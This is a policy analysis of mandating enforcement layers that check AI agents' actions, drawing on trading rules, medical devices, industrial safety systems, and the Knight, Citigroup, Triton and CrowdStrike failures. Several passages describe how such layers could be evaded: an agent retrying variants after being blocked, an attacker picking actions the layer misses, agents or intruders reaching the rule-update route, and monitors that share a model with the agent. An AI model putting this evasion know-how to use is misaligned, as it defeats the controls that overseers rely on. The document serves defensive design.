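The grid standards require checks on where a command comes from, but not on whether it is safe. American securities rules go further and have, since July 2011, required brokers to check stock market orders automatically, including their size and price, before the orders reach an exchange.

### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why. A broker sends orders to an exchange under its own identifier and is legally responsible for them. By 2010, some brokers were letting large customers, such as hedge funds, use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange, which was faster and kept the customers' strategies confidential. The most extreme version was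 "naked" access, in which orders reached the exchange without any checks and the broker might not know what was being sent in its name. Some brokers just relied on their customers' assurances.

The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Under the rule, a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders, whether single or in bursts, that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate other orders. At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

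The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks, because a hedge fund that wants speed has good reason to loosen them. The rule has a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said in 2014 that such a customer could take over certain regulatory checks only if it was better placed to run them and was not trading for its own account.

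Exclusive control prevents customers from changing the check, but it doesn't stop the broker's own traders from doing so. A bank that runs its own payment agent is more like a broker trading with its own money. Applying the same rule to banks would let the bank's accounts team set its own limits unless the law also specified who inside the bank could change them.

The rule is partly prescriptive, since it fixes when the check happens and who controls it, but the broker sets the limits. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters the SEC received supported the rule's goal. The SEC also expected a single standard to stop firms from choosing the market with the weakest rules. This fits the argument about competition, because a broker that checked orders while its rivals did not would have been slower.

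### The European rules

The EU has similar rules for firms that trade by algorithm under MiFID II, a law that has applied since January 2018. Its technical standards require automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on how many messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a kill function, which can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. The American rule doesn't mention one. Britain kept similar requirements after it left the EU, including a duty to test and monitor trading systems.

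Like the stop button in the EU's AI Act, a kill function helps only once somebody has noticed the problem.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, when the rule had been in force for about a year, a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

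Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had switched the old function on. When orders with that signal arrived, the eighth server began to trade and kept trading after the customers' orders were complete.

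In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse.

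Knight checked for mistaken orders, but mostly before they reached the router. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. One control in the router limited order prices, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these orders had.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Knight relied on people watching a screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

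Before the market opened, Knight's system sent 97 emails mentioning the error, but staff did not generally read such messages. The technology team later made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The yearly review and certification did not help either. Knight's compliance staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an honest drafting error, but even a correctly worded certificate would have rested on the same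 incomplete review.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was tiny compared with the trading loss, most of which Knight could have avoided with an automatic limit it was already legally required to have. The case is awkward for both sides of the debate about agents, because neither the mandate nor the prospect of losing hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money led Knight to install the right check.

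### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Citigroup's checks in London were better placed and stopped most of a much larger mistake. Two British regulators together fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. Most of the figures below come from the *Final Notice* (2024) issued by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

On 2 May 2022 a trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of as the dollar value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion.

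The system responded with 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. A second window then showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

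| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits stopped part of it at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended part of it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Part of it was still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

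In the roughly 14 minutes after the order went in, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. That was only 0.3% of the mistaken order, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The checks were only part of the reason so little of the order was sold, since the trading program was also spreading the sales over the day and the trader noticed the mistake in time.

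Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important check, a hard limit on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. London had only a soft limit, set at $100 million. The FCA says a hard limit would have cancelled the whole order. Because a data feed was down, the soft limit displayed a message that it could not find the basket's value and let the trader continue, so in effect it failed open.

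Other limits were too loose. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The desk that monitored electronic trading had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years.

The case for independent control of enforcement layers otherwise lacks this kind of evidence. There was a sensible reason to loosen the check, but no comparable pressure to tighten it again. The Prudential Regulation Authority says it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, as had the bank's own risk and compliance staff. It also found that the bank tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

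The people monitoring trades also failed to intervene in time. The usual team was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

### What the rule has achieved

The rule's clearest achievement was banning naked access. It is much harder to tell whether it made trading mistakes rarer. In 2010 the SEC said such incidents happened "with some regularity", which is too vague to compare with later years. The public also rarely learns about orders that brokers block, though it does learn about failures like Knight's. American exchanges have since limited how far a share's price can move in a short time, so even a proven fall in damaging errors would not be due to the rule alone.

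Some brokers still struggle to comply. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set unreasonable limits, leave certain types of order out of their checks, or cannot show why they chose a threshold. Some don't make sure that temporary increases are reversed, as happened with Citigroup's pandemic threshold. Others use an outside supplier's controls without understanding how they work, or let an exchange set limits that the broker is supposed to control. The report is evidence that these problems persist, but it doesn't show how common they are because it doesn't give the number of firms with each fault.

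FINRA also says that better firms tell staff how to handle an order held by a soft limit, require a written reason for releasing it, and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. These steps are far more demanding than a button that overrides hundreds of warnings at once.

The limits seem easy to change. Citigroup tightened or added four of them within 11 days of the incident, although it did not expect to finish its wider repairs until the end of 2025. An extra millisecond for the checks doesn't matter to someone saving for retirement, but it can make a high-speed trader lose a deal. However, no broker can now gain that time by skipping the checks.

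### How far the comparison with agents goes

A stock market order is unusually easy to check. It has only a few fields, such as the stock, quantity and price, and constantly updated market prices provide an independent estimate of what the price should be. Every order must also pass through a connection to a trading venue, which is an obvious place for the check. Even so, Knight put its checks in the wrong place, and Citigroup's trader confused two fields.

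Payments come closest to this, followed by pump settings with a known safe range. Most office work is much harder to check, as are the grid switching orders discussed earlier. A hospital, for example, has no equivalent of a market price for checking whether an agent should merge two patient records. A law modelled on Rule 15c3-5 would therefore work best for a short list of numerical actions.

One of the checks Knight lacked could also be used outside trading. If an employer gives an agent 212 invoices to pay, an enforcement layer can count the payments and stop the agent before it makes a 213th. The layer doesn't have to interpret the invoices, but it needs a reliable record of the task.

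Citigroup's experience also suggests that agents should face hard limits wherever possible. A soft warning would protect nobody if the agent could dismiss it, and a person faced with 711 warnings at once would be tempted to dismiss them carelessly, as happened at Citigroup.

### AI agents that trade

Brokers may soon have to apply the rule to trades placed by AI agents. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced that customers could let AI agents trade shares for them, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). An agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there, which is a simple hard limit. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, explains that customers can choose to approve trades or let the agent trade without asking. Robinhood's terms make the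 customer responsible for the agent's trades either way.

Rule 15c3-5 applies regardless of who or what decided to place an order, so a broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange must check it as it would a person's. One problem the lawyers raise is that bans on market manipulation often depend on intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent trades. A broker can enforce a limit on order size without resolving that question.

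Regulators have said little about how the rule applies to agents. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) lists agents that execute trades among the types FINRA has observed, and refers firms to a 2024 notice reminding them that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. SEC Chairman Atkins has praised a gradual approach to new technology. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), he recalled that in the 1990s the agency let electronic trading systems develop before it wrote rules designed for them.

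In June 2026, seven House Democrats asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended limits on AI agents' funding, positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving their trades (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They did not mention Rule 15c3-5, which already requires some of these limits.

The rule would do little about some of their other concerns. Its limits mainly protect brokers and markets, so an agent could lose a customer's entire deposit through small trades at normal prices without triggering them. The letter also warns that agents trained on similar data might all sell at once. Each order could pass its own broker's checks while the combined selling drove prices down.

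## Medical devices and industrial safety systems

The trading rules make the broker that sends an order responsible for checking it. Medical device law puts most of the burden on the manufacturer, which must satisfy a regulator before selling the device. Engineers in oil refineries and chemical plants go further and calculate how often a safeguard may fail.

### Who is responsible for a medical device

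The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) explains that a new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, regardless of its risk, and needs approval before sale. The FDA can move it to class II if requirements written for that type of device, called "special controls", give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Other manufacturers can then usually enter the market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

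A hospital that buys the device has lighter duties. It must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, but it doesn't have to prove the device is safe. This division makes sense for a pump, because one manufacturer can test a design that thousands of hospitals will use in much the same way. It suits AI agents less well, because a hospital creates much of the risk after the sale, when it connects an agent to its records and decides what the agent may change.

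### Which hospital agents count as devices

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and clinical guidelines.
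- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The guidance is not binding and doesn't mention AI agents, so the fifth row below is an inference. The last row is based on a separate exclusion for administrative software in the same law.

| What the software does | Is it a device? | Why |
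|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for heart failure and shows the guidelines behind them | No | A doctor chooses and can check the reasons |
| Recommends one antibiotic for a doctor to consider | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | A doctor can still review the advice |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis | Yes | Staff have too little time to review the basis |
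| Measures a suspected tumour on a scan | Yes | It analyses a medical image |
| Enters medication orders without asking a doctor | Probably | It replaces the doctor's judgement |
| Sends bills or schedules appointments | No | It does administrative work |

The second row reflects a looser approach. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the 2022 version held back innovation by imposing conditions that were arguably not in the law.

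Much therefore depends on whether a person reviews the output. A developer could sell an agent that drafts medication orders for doctors to sign, and if it met all four conditions, no regulator would examine it before sale. If the doctors signed nearly every draft without reading it, the agent would in practice be prescribing. FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, but approval fatigue also affects people who have plenty of time.

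An enforcement layer might itself be a medical device. Software that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs can qualify for the exclusion, but a layer that refuses an agent's order gives no recommendation, so it might not qualify. It is unclear from the guidance how FDA would treat it. A law that required hospitals to install such a layer could oblige them to buy a product that needs FDA's permission before it can be sold.

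### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse enters, and one extra digit can multiply the dose by ten. "Smart" pumps compare the rate with limits in a drug library. The manufacturer supplies the software, and each hospital customises the library. Nurses can override a soft limit after a warning, but not a hard limit. They can also run the pump in basic mode, which skips the library.

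The clearest evidence for hard limits comes from an American intensive care unit for newborns. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts. The pumps stopped all 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at many times the permitted dose and one at 29 times. A review of 20 of the attempts found that five may have been nurses deliberately setting a high rate to fill the tubing faster, not mistakes.

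Soft limits had much less effect. Nurses overrode 79% of the warnings about doses above a soft maximum, although they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such a warning.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, which analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. For every 100 infusions that used the pumps' drug library, there were about 33 alerts, of which only two or three came from hard limits. Staff overrode about 93% of soft-limit alerts and 98% of alerts about a large change in rate. Many overrides were probably correct, because nurses often raise a dose in steps on purpose. But this many alerts may well cause approval fatigue.

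Hard limits produced 68% of what the researchers called "good catches", alerts that led staff to change the settings. That figure overstates the effect of hard limits, because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, even though a nurse who reached a hard limit could leave the drug library and programme the pump by hand. The researchers had no data on whether the original settings would have hurt anyone. They all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

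Staff in that study bypassed the library for about 4% of infusions, and for 27% at the worst site. Staff in the newborn unit bypassed it for 13%, partly because it lacked many of the fluids that nurses used. Supervision may reduce bypassing. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes a hospital system where pharmacists and nurses could see immediately when someone had bypassed the library. All six intensive care units with this reporting used the library every time, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Intensive care units differ from other wards, so the reporting may not explain the whole gap.

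It is less clear that smart pumps reduce errors overall. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observed 2,008 infusions at 16 English hospital trusts. They found errors in 10.3% of infusions with smart pumps and 10.8% of those with other pumps. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or to show much about rare, severe overdoses. They also found that the drug library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions, so the software had no limit to apply.

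Even a complete library covers only some mistakes. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* (Blandford, Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. Its researchers estimated that smart pumps would have prevented only one of these 51 errors. A rate can be wrong for the patient and still be within the limits for the drug. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes another newborn unit, where only 21 of 601 reported medication errors involved a wrong rate.

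A stand-alone pump checks the rate against a general range, not against the doctor's order. Some hospitals now connect pumps to the orders, which makes more errors detectable. An enforcement layer for an agent would benefit from a similar link to a record of the agent's task. A hospital could also block the agent from using basic mode but keep it available to nurses, who sometimes need it in an emergency.

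### Automated insulin systems

Some people with type 1 diabetes use a system that adjusts their insulin automatically. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. The FDA regulates these as three separate types of device, so that manufacturers can design parts that work with one another's products. The controller is far simpler than an AI agent, but like an agent connected to a critical system, it sends commands to equipment that can kill someone.

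The special controls for the pump require it to authenticate the controller, keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds, and record every command it receives and every dose it delivers. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) normally allows the controller to connect only to sensors and pumps that FDA has cleared for this use. The manufacturer must also provide clinical evidence that the controller works in the people who will use it.

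If the connection fails, stopping all insulin would be dangerous, and so would following an old command. The rules for both parts therefore require the system to maintain safe treatment, and FDA gives the example of a pump that returns to a safe preset rate. The Omnipod 5, a commercial system, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a copy of its clearance published by Innolitics. In that mode, it gives no more than the patient's preprogrammed background insulin. A water company could design its enforcement layer similarly, so that if the layer failed, the water pumps would return to conventional automatic control instead of stopping or being left to an unchecked agent.

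The pump's special controls don't require it to check whether each dose suits the patient. If a faulty sensor reports high glucose, the controller may order too much insulin, and the pump may deliver it because the command is within bounds. When FDA authorised the first controller, it acknowledged that wrong calculations, lost connections and cyber attacks could still cause harm, MobiHealthNews reported. The system's safety depends on the sensor, the controller and the pump, so FDA sets standards for each. Clinical trials are practical for the controller because it does one job. They would be harder to run for a general-purpose agent in a hospital, which might do hundreds.

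FDA also requires the controller's manufacturer to agree with the makers of the connected devices on who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate failures. A similar agreement between a bank and its suppliers would make it harder for them to blame each other for an agent's mistake.

### Separate safety systems in industry

Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites commonly follow IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A safety system monitors the plant for dangerous conditions and does very little else. For example, it shuts the valve that feeds a vessel if the pressure in the vessel passes a fixed limit.

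The standard requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that its faults can't compromise the safety system, unless the company builds both to the stricter safety requirements. The safety system usually has its own sensor, computer and valve. A programming mistake in the ordinary system may let the pressure rise, but it won't stop the safety system's valve from closing.

IEC 61511 is a performance rule in its main features. The company estimates how often a dangerous condition will arise, decides how rare accidents must be, and works out how reliable the safeguard has to be. The basic formula is:

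F = D × P

F is the frequency of accidents, D is the frequency of dangerous demands (occasions when the safeguard has to act), and P is the probability that the safeguard fails on demand.

Engineers can often estimate P from tests. Suppose a safety valve sticks open once in 50 years on average, and the company tests it every year. The fault stays hidden until the next test, which is about six months on average. The valve is therefore out of action 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5), so P is 0.01.

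### The arithmetic for an agent

Suppose an agent at a gas company proposes ten dangerous actions a year, and each one causes an accident unless an enforcement layer blocks it. Without the layer, there would be ten accidents a year. If the layer misses one dangerous action in a hundred, there would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, or an average of one every ten years.

If the company wanted no more than one accident in a thousand years, the layer could miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. The company could instead reduce D, the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes, for instance by removing its access to the most dangerous valves. Halving D prevents as many accidents as halving the layer's miss rate, and it may be much easier.

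This calculation assumes that the layer's misses have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. Let c be the share of dangerous actions whose cause also defeats the layer. A broken pressure gauge could do this if both the agent and the layer relied on it. The formula becomes:

F = D × [(1 − c) × P + c]

| Layer's miss rate when it works independently | Share of dangerous actions with a shared cause | Accidents a year |
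|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.009 |

With a shared cause behind one dangerous action in ten, the company has about one accident a year instead of one every ten years. Making the layer ten times better barely reduces accidents, because the rate can't fall below D × c, which is one a year here. A second gauge that only the layer used would help far more. Another layer that read the same broken gauge would not help, however good its rules were.

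The simple formula also doesn't work for every agent safeguard. IEC 61511 uses P for safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year. If a valve had to act ten times a year and got stuck, it would soon cause an accident and the company would repair it, so multiplying ten by 0.01 would count the same fault several times. The multiplication still works for a layer that misses a random one in a hundred actions, but not for one that has crashed and stayed down unnoticed.

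### The attack on a Saudi plant

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They went through the plant's networks to reach a computer that engineers used to program the Triconex safety controllers. From there they installed malware, later named Triton, that could read and rewrite the controllers' instructions. With the safety system disabled, an attack on the ordinary control system could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

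Each controller had several processors that checked one another. The attackers gave themselves away when their altered code failed one of these checks and the controllers shut the plant down safely. The plant had two emergency shutdowns that year, and nobody recognised the first as an attack. Triton could change the controllers because someone had left a physical key on them in the position that allows programming. The United States later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the attack and charged one of its employees.

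The case supports designs that fail closed, since the shutdown protected the plant and exposed the intruders. It also shows that a separate controller's independence depends on how people can change it. People also need a way to update an enforcement layer's rules. If an agent could reach that update route, or an intruder could take over the account of an employee who uses it, the layer might keep running normally with rules that no longer protected anything. Sharing a password between the layer and other systems could let one breach compromise them all. One remedy is to require a physical step, such as turning a key, before anyone can loosen a limit, and to check that people turn the key back afterward.

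### Whether anyone can estimate the failure rate

For an enforcement layer, P combines several kinds of failure, and some are much easier to measure than others. A company can record how often the layer's software crashes. It can also easily test fixed limits, and if it tries every route the agent could use, the remaining miss rate for a narrow numerical rule may be very low.

Dangers that no rule covers are harder to deal with. In the formula, they have the same effect as a shared cause because the layer always misses them. In the study of 51 infusion errors, a pump that enforced its limits perfectly would still have missed 50. Nobody has comparable figures for agents at utilities or banks, so any estimate of the share of dangers a layer covers there is largely a guess.

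Waiting for real failures to test the layer would take too long. By the earlier rule for reliability tests, a company would need about 300 dangerous actions, all blocked, to be 95% confident that the layer misses fewer than one in a hundred. At ten a year, that would take 30 years, and the company would replace the agent many times in that time. It could invent 300 dangerous actions and test them in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to actions like the ones it thought of. The layer's own log would help to estimate D, but it wouldn't identify the dangerous actions that the layer had allowed.

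Unlike pressure in a vessel, an agent can also try another way after it is blocked. If it tries up to four variations of each dangerous action, ten intended actions a year become as many as 50 attempts that the layer has to stop. At a miss rate of one in a hundred, that could mean almost one accident every two years instead of one every ten. An attacker who could study the layer would do more damage, because he would choose the actions it misses.

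Industrial engineers have a similar problem with software, since programming errors don't cause failures at a steady rate as wear in a valve does. The safety standards therefore mainly prescribe how companies must design, review and test the software, rather than requiring a failure rate. If a safeguard runs in an ordinary control system and doesn't meet the full safety requirements, IEC 61511 also lets the company assume that it prevents at most about nine accidents in ten. Under that assumption, the gas company's agent would still cause one accident a year.

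## Vendor lock-in and shared points of failure

Critics of a mandate worry about lock-in and shared failures, because a law that made every utility, bank and hospital install an enforcement layer might leave them dependent on a few suppliers. If thousands of companies bought the same layer, one fault in it could affect them all on the same day, whereas a broken gauge that misleads both an agent and its enforcement layer harms one gas company.

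### Who sells enforcement layers

Cloud companies include an enforcement layer in the services they already sell for building agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes the one that Amazon's cloud business released in March. Customers can write rules in ordinary English, and the service converts them into Cedar, a policy language. A gateway then checks each request from the agent to a tool against those rules.

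Large security companies have mostly entered the AI security market by buying start-ups. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by the research firm Forrester, lists eight that spent more than $2 billion on such purchases in 18 months. Check Point paid about $300 million for Lakera, which makes guardrails for language models and agents. A bank that chose a small independent supplier may therefore become a customer of a large one. Forrester expects customers to get these controls inside products they already use, such as firewalls. For now, though, customers have many sellers to choose from. According to Palo Alto Networks' *What’s shaping the AI agent security market in 2026*, almost every security company says it has a product for agents.

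Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents a free, open-source layer that works with many companies' agent frameworks. Microsoft says agent governance is too important for any single vendor to control, and hopes to hand the project to a foundation.

That hadn't happened when the consultancy Rubinlake reviewed the toolkit. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* found that one person did most of the work on it, that new versions could break existing installations, and that no company had publicly reported using it in production. The toolkit also judges each step separately, so it could miss a leak made up of permitted steps. Rubinlake sensibly recommends a trial on a non-critical system, but that doesn't much help a hospital that has a legal deadline to meet.

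### Where dependence comes from

Suppose a bank wants to replace its enforcement layer after five years. If the supplier keeps the rules in a proprietary format, the bank must rewrite and retest all of them. The bank also needs the old logs, both for auditors and because some rules depend on what the agent has already done. A new layer without the day's total for each payee would let through a second €9,000 payment to the builder. And if the layer works only with one company's agents, the bank may have to replace those too.

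Companies rarely change their main security software. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) reports that suppliers keep more than 90% of their customers, which implies that customers stay for a decade or more. PitchBook, which does research for investors, attributes this to the difficulty and risk of switching, though some customers are presumably satisfied.

A mandate could make the problem worse if the regulator published a list of approved products, because a free project or a bank's own engineers might not want to pay for certification. The list could still be long, as it is for payment card scanning companies. But two of those approved services used the same scanner, so a merchant could have switched from one to the other and kept the same blind spots.

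### How easily deployers could switch

Open policy languages are the most mature remedy. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a free program that decides whether to allow a request. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) reports that the project had reached the foundation's highest level of maturity, with maintainers from four organisations. Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open* reports that Apple later hired the founders and several senior engineers of Styra, the company that created the program and sold tools for it. Open Policy Agent announced that its licence and governance would not change, so deployers that used only the free program could carry on as before.

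Cedar is newer as an independent project. Amazon developed it, and CNCF accepted it in October 2025 at the "sandbox" level, the earliest of three. Its advantage is that software can analyse its rules, for example to confirm that a rewritten policy still grants the same permissions. This would be very useful to a bank moving its rules to a new supplier.

But an open language makes only part of a layer portable. Amazon's customers can take their Cedar rules elsewhere, but the rules attach to Amazon's gateway, and another gateway may name the tools and users differently. Microsoft explains in its description of a proposed standard, the Agent Control Specification, that Rego and Cedar don't represent an agent's working cycle. They don't specify when to consult the rules, what information to supply, or how to carry out the decision. Each agent framework handles these steps differently, so companies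 have to adapt the same policy for each one.

Microsoft's specification defines eight points at which a layer can check an agent, including just before and just after it uses a tool. It sets a standard format for the information the rules receive. In Microsoft's example, the same rule against emailing outsiders produces the same result in two programming languages. But the specification was still a beta version, and the software that runs the agent has to supply the history, so the bank would still have to move its running totals itself.

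The Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents and tools from different companies a common format for requests. A gateway that supports this format can check many agents without a separate connection to each. Many companies now use the protocol, but it doesn't cover commands an agent runs directly on its own computer.

In the EU, the Data Act also helps. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to let customers move to a rival. As adopted, it normally limits the notice period to two months and the move to 30 days, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. Providers of software services must hand over the customer's data in a common format, which should make logs easier to move, but they don't have to make the customer's rules work in a competitor's layer.

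Finally, a deployer could build its own layer. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* names Open Policy Agent, Kong Gateway and NeMo Guardrails as options that companies can run themselves. A large bank has the engineers to combine and maintain these tools, but most community hospitals don't. A right to build would therefore mainly protect the deployers with the most bargaining power.

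Lock-in is therefore a real drawback of a mandate, but it is manageable if the law doesn't favour particular products. The bank could rewrite its three payment rules in another language in an afternoon, but a hospital with hundreds of rules tied to one supplier's records system would find switching much harder.

### When the agent's developer also sells the layer

A developer knows its own agent well, including the routes it might take to a protected system. But the developer also wants the agent to look useful, so it has a reason to set loose limits by default.

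How much this matters depends on the kind of check. The bank can set and test a fixed limit itself, so it matters little who wrote the software. A model judge from the agent's developer is more worrying, because it may well run on a model similar to the agent's. In a reply to a Financial Stability Board consultation, Certavixx Technologies warns of this risk when an AI monitor shares models, data or other dependencies with the system it monitors. By the gas company's figures, a shared cause behind even a tenth of dangerous actions removes most of a layer's benefit.

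A security vendor that is independent of an agent's developer may not stay that way. *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave*, a blog post, lists OpenAI's planned purchase of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems. After the purchase, a bank that used Promptfoo to test OpenAI's agents would rely on OpenAI for the test.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best evidence about shared failure comes from Falcon, a CrowdStrike security product that many organisations had installed on nearly all their computers to monitor them for attacks. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash each time they started. Staff had to repair each affected machine by hand, which took some organisations days.

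Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. The company had almost 18% of the market for its kind of security software, according to the trade site Just Drinks. A supplier therefore doesn't need a monopoly to cause an international outage, and one could still happen with five or six competing suppliers of enforcement layers.

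Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by checking remotely whether their internet services responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. The researchers could not confirm the cause at each hospital or measure harm to patients. But in one of their two sets of measurements, they counted 128 failures on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day beforehand, so coincidence explains very few of those failures.

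Some critics blame security rules for the scale of the outage. Nolan (2024), in *Consequences of Compliance*, argues that certification requirements created a "captive market" for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. She adds that a company can prove it has installed such a product much more easily than it can prove it has divided its network well or limited its users' permissions. This is plausible, and it fits what happened with payment card security. But Nolan, a software engineer, gives no figures on why companies bought Falcon. TechRadar's *The tech industry's vulnerabilities exposed by CrowdStrike outage* suggests that 50% to 90% of affected companies would have escaped the outage if they hadn't installed such software only to comply with rules. That range appears to be a guess. Security standards generally require a type of protection, not a brand, and companies often choose a well-known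 supplier without legal pressure.

The more useful lesson is about updates. CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to all customers at once, and they could not delay it. Nolan points out that a gradual release would have exposed such a severe fault within minutes, though it would have left some customers briefly unprotected against new attacks. She also mentions crash rejection, in which a program discards a new configuration that makes it crash. Suppliers of enforcement layers could do both, and they have less reason to hurry, since a limit on payments rarely needs to change within the hour.

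An enforcement layer should also do less damage when it fails than Falcon did. Falcon's fault disabled whole computers, while a broken gateway stops only the agents behind it. The damage stays limited as long as people or conventional software can take over the agents' work. If a hospital has stopped training staff to do that work, losing the agent may be nearly as bad as losing the computers.

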